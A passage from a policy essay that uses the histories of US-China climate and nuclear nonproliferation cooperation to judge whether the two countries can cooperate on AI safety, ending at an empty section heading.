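Beijing also presents itself as a partner to the rest of the world. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. On the same day, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of its 13 points are about development, covering computing power, data, open-source software, technical standards, and training for poorer countries. On safety, the plan calls for testing systems, grading them by risk,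 and sharing information about threats. It gives the United Nations the leading role in setting global rules.

This offer appeals to many governments because they have few chips and fear that American and Chinese companies will leave them behind. At the 2026 conference China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times. The United States has also backed part of this agenda. In 2024 the two countries co-sponsored each other's non-binding resolutions at the United Nations, China's on helping poorer countries use AI and America's on safe and trustworthy AI.

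American officials now see a bid for influence. The White House's AI plan, published three days before China's, promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Transformer quotes Bessent as saying that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard. Chinese commentators accuse Washington of the same thing. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, said that Washington was using AI talks to push rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage.

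China's offer can be both useful and self-interested. The World Bank lends to poor countries and also gives influence to the United States, which hosts it and has always nominated its president. The rules of China's organisation will be better evidence of its purpose than the speeches about it. It would look more like a partnership if members could outvote China and if it published unflattering safety tests of Chinese models. If it mainly helped Chinese companies sell equipment and set technical standards, the American suspicion would be justified.

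### Chinese scholars who see a rivalry

Only some Chinese experts share the official optimism. Wang Wen, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, welcomed the May formula as a shift away from "negative characterisations" such as great-power competition, according to The Nightly's *President Xi Jinping lauds 'new positioning' in Chinese ties with US*. But Yan Xuetong expects intense competition over the next decade. Wang Jisi, Hu Ran and Zhao Jianwei of Peking University wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that Chinese strategists expected Washington to keep trying to contain China whoever won that year's presidential election.

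Xiao (2026) criticises talk of a race but doesn't expect partnership either. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao writes that the two countries may find it "difficult to become partners in the AI field" and calls strategic trust between them unrealistic. Part of the difficulty, the essay explains, is that Western security officials tend to think rules and inspections can build trust gradually, while in Chinese diplomacy trust more often has to come first. Each government can therefore end up waiting for the other, because Americans want proof before they relax controls and Chinese officials want the controls relaxed before they offer proof.

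Xiao proposes cooperating on work that needs little trust: exchanging methods for testing models, agreeing on terms, rehearsing what to do when an AI system fails, and warning each other of accidents. Americans who call China a rival propose much the same work. The two sides still disagree about Taiwan and chips, and the official Chinese case for partnership depends on both issues.

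## Whether cooperation survives quarrels over other issues: the climate record

Any joint work on AI safety would have to survive disputes over Taiwan and chips. Continuing to cooperate on one issue despite quarrels over others is called compartmentalisation. Its opposite, linkage, makes cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's behaviour elsewhere. The United States and China, which together emit roughly 40 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, have tried both on climate change. Since 2009 they have made each other detailed promises on climate and clean energy, and official cooperation has broken down three times.

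### A research centre and a treaty on refrigerants

Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center in Beijing in November 2009. They planned for at least $150 million in public and private money over five years to fund research on cleaner coal, vehicles and buildings, according to the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center* (2009). Each government funded its own scientists. The US Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million by 2015, according to GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a review by Congress's auditors.

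The two governments set rules about inventions before any research began. An annex to the founding agreement covered how each country could share or license them, and participants in each field had to agree on a more detailed plan. They promised to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences for joint inventions, meaning the owner could license the same invention to several companies. One American participant told the auditors that the plan helped it get the terms it wanted when a Chinese company sought exclusive rights to its technology.

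By the end of 2015 the centre's researchers had applied for 26 patents and launched 15 products. But the American participants had shared technology they already owned in only 3 of more than 80 projects. They exchanged less sensitive material instead. Vehicle researchers shared the results of battery tests, which saved months of work. Coal researchers used data from a Chinese power station to show that capturing carbon at an American power station could cost much less than expected. GAO could not say whether these results were worth the money, because the Department of Energy had set no targets.

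Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University studied 434 clean-energy agreements between China and other countries and counts the centre among the successes, according to Legal Planet's *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*. Others in Washington were more suspicious of joint research. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* reports that in 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the two countries' general science agreement and that China had commercialised without any benefit to the United States. That figure covers far more than the centre, so it is not evidence that the centre's own rules failed.

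An agreement on refrigerants had larger effects. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and many warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Manufacturers adopted them to replace ozone-damaging chemicals that countries were phasing out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed for four years that the treaty also cover HFCs, and China had resisted.

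Xi changed that position when he met Obama at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013, a shift that Hart (2013) examined days later in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*. The two presidents agreed to use the protocol's "expertise and institutions" to phase down HFCs. A worldwide phase-down could avoid emissions equal to 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, about two years of global emissions at the time, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013). That September, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*, they agreed to set up a group under the protocol to discuss an amendment, costs and financial help.

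Almost 200 countries adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It requires the United States to cut its use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 and China to cut its use by 80 percent by 2045. China joined in 2021. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, less than seven weeks after China had suspended climate talks with the United States. The treaty's timetable did not depend on talks between the two governments.

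### Targets and statements, 2014 to 2024

In February 2014, the United States and China agreed in the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* to share their plans for emissions after 2020. Obama and Xi announced the resulting targets in Beijing on 12 November. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20 percent of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels by then. The White House estimated in its *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* that China would have to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other clean power to reach that share. That was close to the total generating capacity of the United States at the time. Neither country was legally bound, and each stated only what it "intends" to achieve.

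The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took a similar form, and more than 190 countries set their own non-binding targets. The first Trump administration then withdrew from the agreement. Under President Biden, the special envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua restarted the bilateral work in Shanghai with the *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (U.S. Department of State, 2021).

They went further that November at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), China promised a national plan on methane, another strong greenhouse gas, before the next year's conference. The two sides also planned a methane meeting in the first half of 2022 and a working group that would meet regularly. China's promise to Washington was new, because China had stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge that other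 countries launched a week earlier, as Dialogue Earth's *China and the US give surprise declaration on climate cooperation* noted.

Delivery was slow. China published its methane plan in November 2023, a year late and without an overall target for cutting emissions. The working group first met in May 2024. China also said it would reduce its coal use during its 2026–2030 five-year plan, but it is too early to say whether it will.

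Kerry and Xie returned to Sunnylands in November 2023. In the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023), they agreed to start the working group at last, to advance at least five large carbon-capture projects in each country by 2030, and to set 2035 targets that covered the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. The last promise mattered because China's earlier headline targets had covered only carbon dioxide. China kept that promise in September 2025, as the United States was again leaving the Paris Agreement, when Xi announced that China would cut its total greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10 percent from their peak by 2035. Many climate analysts thought the cut was too small.

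### The oasis and the desert

When Kerry visited Tianjin in September 2021, Wang Yi told him by video link that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) gives his conditions for improving the relationship, which were that Washington stop treating China as a threat and a rival and respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that Beijing had presented that July. The lists set out American actions and individual cases that China objected to. The bottom lines dealt with much the same subjects as the red lines Xi gave Biden in 2024.

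Washington had tried to rule out such bargaining. According to the Asia Society, Kerry had made it a condition of working with China that climate be kept separate from other issues. Secretary of State Blinken said in the State Department's *The Climate Crisis* that climate was "not a trading card".

Wang's argument has some force because the disputes he wanted addressed affected climate policy directly. In June 2021, for instance, US customs officials blocked imports from a large Chinese supplier of solar-panel materials over allegations of forced labour in Xinjiang. Two Shanghai scholars, Tang and Wang, predicted that climate cooperation would lose momentum because the Biden administration refused to make real concessions elsewhere. But Beijing agreed to the Glasgow declaration only ten weeks after Wang's warning, although Washington had met none of his main conditions. At that point, Beijing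 was mostly threatening to make climate cooperation depend on other disputes, rather than actually doing so.

Beijing carried out the threat the following summer. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and on 5 August China announced eight countermeasures. Three cancelled military talks, four suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, legal assistance, crime and drugs, and the eighth suspended climate talks (China Aerospace Studies Institute, 2022). A Chinese climate expert quoted in *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) defended the decision, saying the visit had damaged the political trust on which any cooperation depends.

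None of the eight measures affected trade, where Chinese companies would have suffered. Beijing probably chose climate partly because Washington seemed to want the talks more, so suspending them would hurt the Americans and do little harm to China. Kerry and Blinken may have made climate a better target by insisting that it was too important to trade away.

Xi and Biden agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali that November, just over three months after the suspension. A dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023 then slowed contact between the governments, and Kerry did not return to Beijing for full talks until July. Wang told him there that climate cooperation still depended on "the overall climate of China and the United States", according to Hong Kong Free Press's *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John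 Kerry says* (2023).

Other quarrels did not stop the climate work. In May 2024, days after the new climate working group met in Washington, Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars and doubled the rate on solar cells. Beijing suspended nuclear arms talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet the group held its second meeting in Beijing in September, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024) reported, and the two sides discussed their targets for 2035. China therefore suspends some talks over unrelated disputes but not others, which makes it hard for Washington to predict which dispute will stop which talks.

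### The longer interruptions came from Washington

American elections have interrupted climate cooperation for far longer than the dispute over Pelosi's visit did. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until November 2020, and Biden brought the country back in February 2021, so it was formally outside for less than four months. But the federal government had largely stopped working with China on climate well before the formal exit.

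Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It took effect on 27 January 2026 and made the United States the only country to have left twice (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). On 7 January 2026, he also ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the 1992 UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments (World Resources Institute, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president may have to rejoin the convention before returning to the agreement.

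| Interruption | Cause | Length | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to April 2021 | American domestic politics: Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement | Nearly four years | Clean Energy Research Center until 2020; work between China and US states such as California |
| August 2022 | Linkage: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | A little over three months until the leaders agreed to resume; about eleven months until full talks in Beijing | Both countries' membership of the Paris Agreement; Kigali Amendment, which the US Senate approved during the suspension |
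| January 2025 onwards | American domestic politics: Trump's second withdrawal | Nearly two years by December 2026, and continuing | China's own targets; contacts through US states, universities and other unofficial groups |

The two causes partly overlap. Trump complained in 2017 that the Paris Agreement was unfair to the United States and easy on China, so rivalry helped him make the case for leaving. But Biden, who also saw China as America's main competitor, rejoined within weeks of taking office. Changes of party in the White House explain these exits and returns much better than changes in relations with Beijing.

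The friendlier relations of 2026 support this reading. While Trump was meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, the United States was officially absent from COP31, the year's UN climate conference, in Turkey. Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that American governors and lawmakers went anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement. The conference ended without an overall deal, but it would be hard to blame the American absence alone, because the immediate reasons were objections from the European Union, Pacific islands and poorer countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

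Local governments had prepared for such a break. Chinese and American officials held a roundtable for them alongside the September 2024 climate meeting in Beijing. China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* interpreted the roundtable as a possible safeguard against Trump's return. States and cities can share experience on buildings, transport and power grids, but they can't commit the United States to a national target.

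### Did the promises reduce emissions?

Sceptics argued from the start that China had promised little. A 2014 commentary in Time said China's pledges were close to what forecasters expected it to do anyway, as its pledges before the 2009 Copenhagen conference had been. But Obama's target would require real effort. The commentary estimated that cheap shale gas might cut American emissions by 11 percent by 2025, and new policies would have to deliver the remaining cuts.

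The record supports part of this criticism. As Ward (2014) pointed out, China had told the United Nations in September 2014 that its emissions would peak as early as possible, so the November announcement mainly put a date on an existing aim. Even the White House expected China's emissions to peak before 2030. AFP reported that experts thought they might already be at or near their peak by September 2024.

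The American target did not come out of the talks either. The White House said the United States could reach it under existing law. The Rhodium Group estimates that US emissions in 2024 were about 20 percent below their 2005 level, well short of the target with a year to go. China added almost 1,300 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity between the end of 2014 and the end of 2024, more than the White House had said China would need from all clean sources by 2030.

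China built all this because its government wanted cleaner air, less imported fuel and a leading position in a growing industry, and because solar panels became very cheap, not because it had promised Obama that it would. It installed a record amount of solar power in 2025, when official climate cooperation with Washington had stopped. Coal use also grew for much of this period. Reason's *New U.S.-China Climate Deal*, a sceptical article on the 2023 statement, reported that emissions from Chinese power stations had more than doubled since 2007, to about 4.7 billion tonnes a year.

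The strongest case for the 2014 announcement is its effect on other countries. For years the United States had said it would not accept limits unless large developing countries did too, and many of those countries said rich countries should go first. Inside Energy & Environment's *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014) argued at the time that other governments found it harder to refuse once the two biggest emitters had announced targets together. This is plausible, and the Paris Agreement followed a year later, but nobody can say how much weaker that agreement would have been without the announcement.

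There is better evidence that the HFC understanding changed something. China had opposed an amendment to the protocol, dropped its opposition after talks between the two presidents, and then accepted a binding timetable. Persuading India and others still took three more years. The bilateral deal worked as well as it did because it could be attached to a functioning treaty, which already had a fund to help developing countries pay for switching chemicals.

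Most of the other statements recorded national plans and gave officials a reason to keep meeting. That has some value if the meetings produce commitments, such as the promise to cover every greenhouse gas. But the number of joint statements is a poor measure of how much the two countries achieved together.

### What carries over to AI

The risk from American elections carries over most directly to AI. A president can abandon an AI understanding as easily as a climate one if Congress has not written it into law, and Chinese officials know this from experience. They have less reason to make demanding promises about AI if they expect the next administration to abandon its commitments. However, AI cooperation may change less from one president to the next, because climate is an unusually partisan subject in the United States.

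Disputes over other issues are also likely to disrupt talks again. The 2022 suspension suggests that Beijing will choose to suspend talks that matter more to Washington than to itself. AI safety talks would be less exposed if China also relied on them, for example for warnings about faults affecting Chinese systems. Washington could also suspend AI talks to punish China over something else.

Participants in the Clean Energy Research Center cooperated for years by settling ownership in advance and exchanging test data, while keeping almost all their existing technology to themselves. AI developers have at least as much to protect, so they would probably be just as reluctant to share theirs.

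### What does not

Climate change does its damage over decades, so missing several months of talks makes little difference to global temperatures, but an AI accident might require a call within hours. The military talks that Beijing cancelled in August 2022 are therefore a closer comparison. They included meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which existed to prevent dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. China cancelled these meetings while its forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, well after the climate talks had restarted. If either government treated an AI incident channel in the same way, the channel would be least reliable when tensions were high and it was most needed.

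Outsiders can also check greenhouse gases in ways that they can't check AI. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising. They used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Instruments in another country could not detect that an AI laboratory in Shanghai or San Francisco had skipped a safety test.

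Clean technology is also a market. A factory owner who buys solar panels for cheap electricity reduces emissions without caring about the climate, and the Chinese company that made them profits from the sale. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Why US-China Rivalry Can Actually Help Fight Climate Change* (2023) argues that competition between the two countries can therefore cut emissions even when their governments aren't talking. But Mehling's *In the Vortex of Great Power Competition* (2025) warns that trade in clean technology can become part of the rivalry. More than half of the clean-energy projects that Chinese companies proposed in the United States since 2022 have stalled or collapsed, according to Rhodium research reported in Gizmodo's *Under Trump, Chinese Firms Have Abandoned Billions in US Clean Energy Projects*.

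Buyers of AI want reliable products, so the market rewards some kinds of safety. But a company that buys an AI model for customer service gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon. Rivalry in solar panels pushes both countries to make more of a product that limits climate change, while rivalry in AI mainly pushes them to build more capable systems, which may increase the danger to both.

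Working together on clean technology is also less risky for national security than working together on AI safety research. A study in *Science*, reported by the South China Morning Post in 2022, found that collaboration on low-carbon technology carried limited risks, while separating the two countries' industries would slow the technology's spread. A better solar panel gives an army little advantage, so the two governments can share such work more freely.

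## Whether rivals can restrain dangerous technology together: the nonproliferation record

Nuclear weapons affect the military balance far more than solar panels do, so they are a harder test of cooperation between rivals and a closer comparison with AI. The United States and China have had the most success in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, less in improving the security of China's nuclear material, and the least in limiting each other's arsenals.

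### How China joined a system it had denounced

The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help any other country build one, and the other members promise not to try to build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear sites through inspections and accounting, which are together known as safeguards.

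China at first rejected such rules. After its first nuclear test in 1964, it called the previous year's partial test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as Pan recalls in *The Foreign Service Journal*. China did not oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to new states in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). In late 1979, the government was short of money for modernisation and told its ministries to sell surplus goods abroad. From 1981 China exported nuclear materials without safeguards, mainly to earn foreign currency.

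China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Before signing, it carried out a final series of tests while the United States, Britain and Russia were observing a pause. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China used these tests to develop lighter, smaller and safer warheads. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

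Yuan's testimony to a US commission, *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (2002), gives several reasons for the change. China came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to itself, because a nuclear North Korea might lead South Korea and Japan to build bombs too. It also worried about its reputation after Iraq's secret weapons programme and China's sale of a reactor to Algeria became public. France's decision to join the NPT added to the pressure. Finally, China wanted American technology and stable relations with Washington.

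### Reactors in exchange for restraint

China wanted American technology, which gave Washington something to bargain with. In 1985 the two governments signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China, but Congress barred its use until the president certified that China was meeting certain nonproliferation conditions. No president did so for more than twelve years.

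In the 1990s, China began to meet the conditions for activating its nuclear agreement with the United States. In September 1995 its foreign minister told the American secretary of state that China would abandon a reactor sale to Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Drops Nuclear Reactor Sale to Iran*. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. In September 1997 it issued export rules with the same list of controlled goods as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports. That October, at a summit with Jiang Zemin, President Clinton announced that he would activate the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord* reported that it could bring American companies billions of dollars in contracts. The agreement took effect in March 1998.

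China's promise on Iran was narrower than some reports suggested. China said in a confidential letter that it would begin no "new nuclear cooperation" with Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East and West Still Divided Despite Summit*. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reported that China could still finish two projects already under way. American officials at the summit also failed to get a firm promise that China would stop selling missiles to Iran.

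Washington also used punishments and other rewards. It imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over missile parts for Pakistan, then lifted them after China made new promises. Between 1989 and 2001, two American presidents issued 20 waivers that let Chinese rockets carry US satellites. Yuan is uncertain what effect the sanctions had but thinks penalties and economic benefits together had some influence. Pan gives American diplomacy more credit, including for China's decision to join the NPT. The timing supports Pan on the export rules and the Iran letter, which China issued shortly before a summit it wanted to succeed. The timing is weaker evidence on the NPT, because China had other reasons to join in 1992 and the American agreement stayed frozen for six more years.

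This bargain resembles the "chips for safety" trade that Singer and Sheehan oppose for AI, because Washington offered technology in return for restraint. However, a buyer can use AI chips for almost anything, while inspectors can visit a reactor after the sale and account for its fuel. Even so, Washington heavily restricted nuclear exports to China in 2018, citing theft and possible military use.

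American experts also advised China on writing and enforcing its export controls. Pan points out that China now uses that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

### The disputed transfers to Pakistan

China was much less willing to restrain itself with Pakistan, a close partner that shares its rivalry with India, and it assisted Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. That help later spread to Libya, which China had never chosen to assist. When Libya gave up its own programme, inspectors found a bomb design in early 2004 that included documents in Chinese and had come through a Pakistani smuggling network.

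In early 1996 American officials learned that a state-owned Chinese company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Yuan writes that observers often cite the sale as an example of weak government control. The Clinton administration decided against sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and China then made its May 1996 promise. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1997) lists an industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment for a Pakistani nuclear facility, dated October 1996, five months after the promise. Yet in January 1998 the Arms Control Association (1998) wrote that there was no evidence China had broken the promise.

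The argument over reactors has lasted longer. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which prohibits reactor sales to countries, such as Pakistan, that do not put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. China has nevertheless taken on five reactors at Pakistan's Chashma site. The United States accepts only the first two as consistent with the rules, because China signed those contracts before it joined.

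US government reports say that Beijing has stopped transferring nuclear technology to weapons programmes, but that Chinese companies have not. In March 2025 Washington blacklisted one of them for contributing to Pakistan's "unsafeguarded nuclear activities". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued in 2017 that Beijing had for 20 years made too little effort to stop such trade, and that "over time it becomes a choice". American pressure therefore changed Chinese rules and government policy more than it changed the behaviour of some Chinese companies. An AI agreement with Beijing would likewise be of limited use if Chinese developers ignored it.

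### North Korea

The United States and China both wanted to stop North Korea from getting the bomb. In August 2003 China began hosting the Six-Party Talks with the United States, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, but it tested its first bomb 13 months later.

The talks still produced some results. In 2007 North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, where it made plutonium, and that September American, Russian and Chinese specialists surveyed the site together to prepare for disabling it. The six governments last met in December 2008, and North Korea quit the following spring. When China later called for new talks, the United States insisted on credible steps towards disarmament, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015).

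Between 2006 and 2017, China voted for every UN Security Council resolution imposing sanctions on North Korea. The last, in December 2017, limited refined oil supplies to 500,000 barrels a year. China accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, so its participation mattered more than any other country's. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018.

This cooperation survived many disputes over Taiwan and trade, but it did not disarm North Korea, and it broke down after relations between Washington, Beijing and Moscow worsened. In May 2022, after new North Korean missile tests, China and Russia vetoed further sanctions that the other 13 members of the council supported. China argued that more sanctions would only increase tension. It had long feared that too much pressure could bring down the North Korean government and leave American forces closer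 to its border. As its rivalry with Washington deepened, China had more reason to value North Korea as a buffer.

Unofficial contacts continued to be useful. Hecker visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 and compared notes with Chinese weapons scientists after each trip. He had seen facilities that the Chinese hadn't, and they could compare North Korea's programme with the early years of their own. Both sides passed what they learned to their governments.

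### Iran

The United States and China were also among the governments that reached a nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors checked that Iran kept to the limits, and in return the other governments lifted many sanctions.

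American and Chinese officials also jointly led the group responsible for redesigning Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak to produce much less plutonium. Iran removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete in January 2016.

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later broke the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. China kept buying Iranian oil despite American sanctions. As with climate policy, a change of president in Washington caused the first break in this cooperation.

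The Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions was designed to work even if the Security Council was divided. If one of the governments in the deal complained that Iran was violating it, the sanctions returned after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so China and Russia could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned at the end of September, but China and Russia refused to recognise them, and the procedure could not make China enforce them.

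After the May 2026 summit, Washington reported an agreement that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. China's accounts left this out, though the position is consistent with its votes and treaty commitments. In Shenzhen that November, Trump also claimed a shared interest in keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. Yet in April, before the summit, the State Department had named entities in China as Iran's main source for a range of ballistic missile equipment. Even if both governments oppose an Iranian bomb, they disagree about how weak Iran should be.

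### Two research reactors in Africa

The most successful joint project was much smaller. China had built small research reactors in several countries, each containing about a kilogram of uranium enriched to around 90 percent. The IAEA treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. One reactor's fuel was therefore too little for a weapon, but a thief could combine it with fuel from elsewhere.

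American and Chinese engineers worked with the IAEA to design replacement fuel enriched to about 13 percent, too low to be practical for a bomb. China first converted its own reactor of this type, near Beijing. Engineers then converted Ghana's in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018, and China took back the weapons-grade fuel. The fuel left Nigeria in December 2018, when the United States and China were already in a trade war and Washington had just restricted nuclear exports to China.

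The work was easy to verify because inspectors could measure the old fuel and watch it leave. Ghana and Nigeria wanted to keep their reactors running, and neither Washington nor Beijing gave up any military advantage. China had also supplied reactors of this type to Pakistan, Iran and Syria, where political conditions made conversion much harder.

### The exchanges between weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists began meeting soon after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. In June 1990 China let five Americans visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in the far west, although it knew that only two were weapons scientists. The other three had ties to intelligence analysis. What American visitors learned about the site's geology and tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more accurately, according to Pan.

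Hecker visited Chinese weapons scientists in 1994, worried that their nuclear material might be as poorly protected as Russia's was after the Soviet collapse. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a single accidental detonation in a weapon's ordinary explosives from setting off a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese scientists wanted to discuss weapon safety, but the State Department limited the new exchange programme mainly to nonproliferation and safeguards. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

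The programme ended the next year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information about America's most advanced nuclear warheads. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that these secrets had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also warned against overlooking how scientific contacts might help safety and nonproliferation.

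China cut off contact with the laboratories for several years. It later offered to resume the exchanges if Washington stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of nuclear security, persuaded the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", so the exchanges never resumed. China's weapons institutes continued working with Russia's.

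Hecker regrets the loss of a view into China's nuclear complex, but his account supports some of the critics' concerns. He writes that Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons complex as a research system much like the American one. A safety exchange can therefore strengthen a rival even if nobody reveals anything classified.

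### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct code. Too many wrong attempts can disable the weapon. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, partly out of concern about its weapons stationed in allied countries.

A government has good reason to want its enemies to use such locks, since a weapon fired by a rogue officer or a thief could kill that government's own people. But locks also have a military use, because a leader who trusts them can spread weapons among mobile launchers and keep the weapons ready to fire with less fear of losing control.

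China asked for help with the technology in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur. Agnew passed the request to Washington, where the Department of Energy said the NPT forbade such help. That argument looks weak, because the treaty bans helping *non-nuclear-weapon* states to build a bomb and counts China as a nuclear-weapon state. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have obtained help from Russia instead.

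In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding investigated why states share safety technology with some rivals but not others. He compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. In the 1960s, American officials described early locks for nuclear weapons to their Soviet counterparts. The locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own from the general idea.

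Later locks were much more complicated because engineers built them deep into the warhead. Explaining them fully requires experts to work together closely, since much of what engineers know is not written down, and the explanation risks revealing how the weapon works. Ding argues that governments manage this risk more easily when their scientists already know and trust each other. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relationships and did extensive work on warhead safety. American scientists never developed comparable ties with China's laboratories before the Cox report, or with Pakistan's after the attacks of September 2001, and could give far less help. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

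Four cases are too few to prove that scientific ties made the difference. The United States also had an unusually strong reason to help Russia, which had thousands of warheads and a collapsing economy. But the findings suggest that governments should introduce their experts to each other before an emergency, and that a safety method is easiest to share while it is still simple enough for the other side to use without detailed help.

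### The nuclear security centre near Beijing

After the laboratory exchanges ended, American experts could still work with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, which terrorists could have spread with ordinary explosives. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre near Beijing, and it opened in March 2016.

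The centre trains people from China and other countries in the region to guard nuclear sites and account for nuclear material. Hecker believes that its lessons also reached China's weapons facilities through the civilian institutes, but concedes that Americans can't be sure how much those facilities adopted. Governments that provide safety assistance often face this problem, because they can see whether a training centre opens but may not know whether a rival's most sensitive sites have become safer.

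The centre has outlasted official cooperation on nuclear security. In July 2026 it hosted an unofficial meeting, which NTI helped organise, where American and Chinese experts discussed subjects such as using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites.

### Limits on each other's weapons

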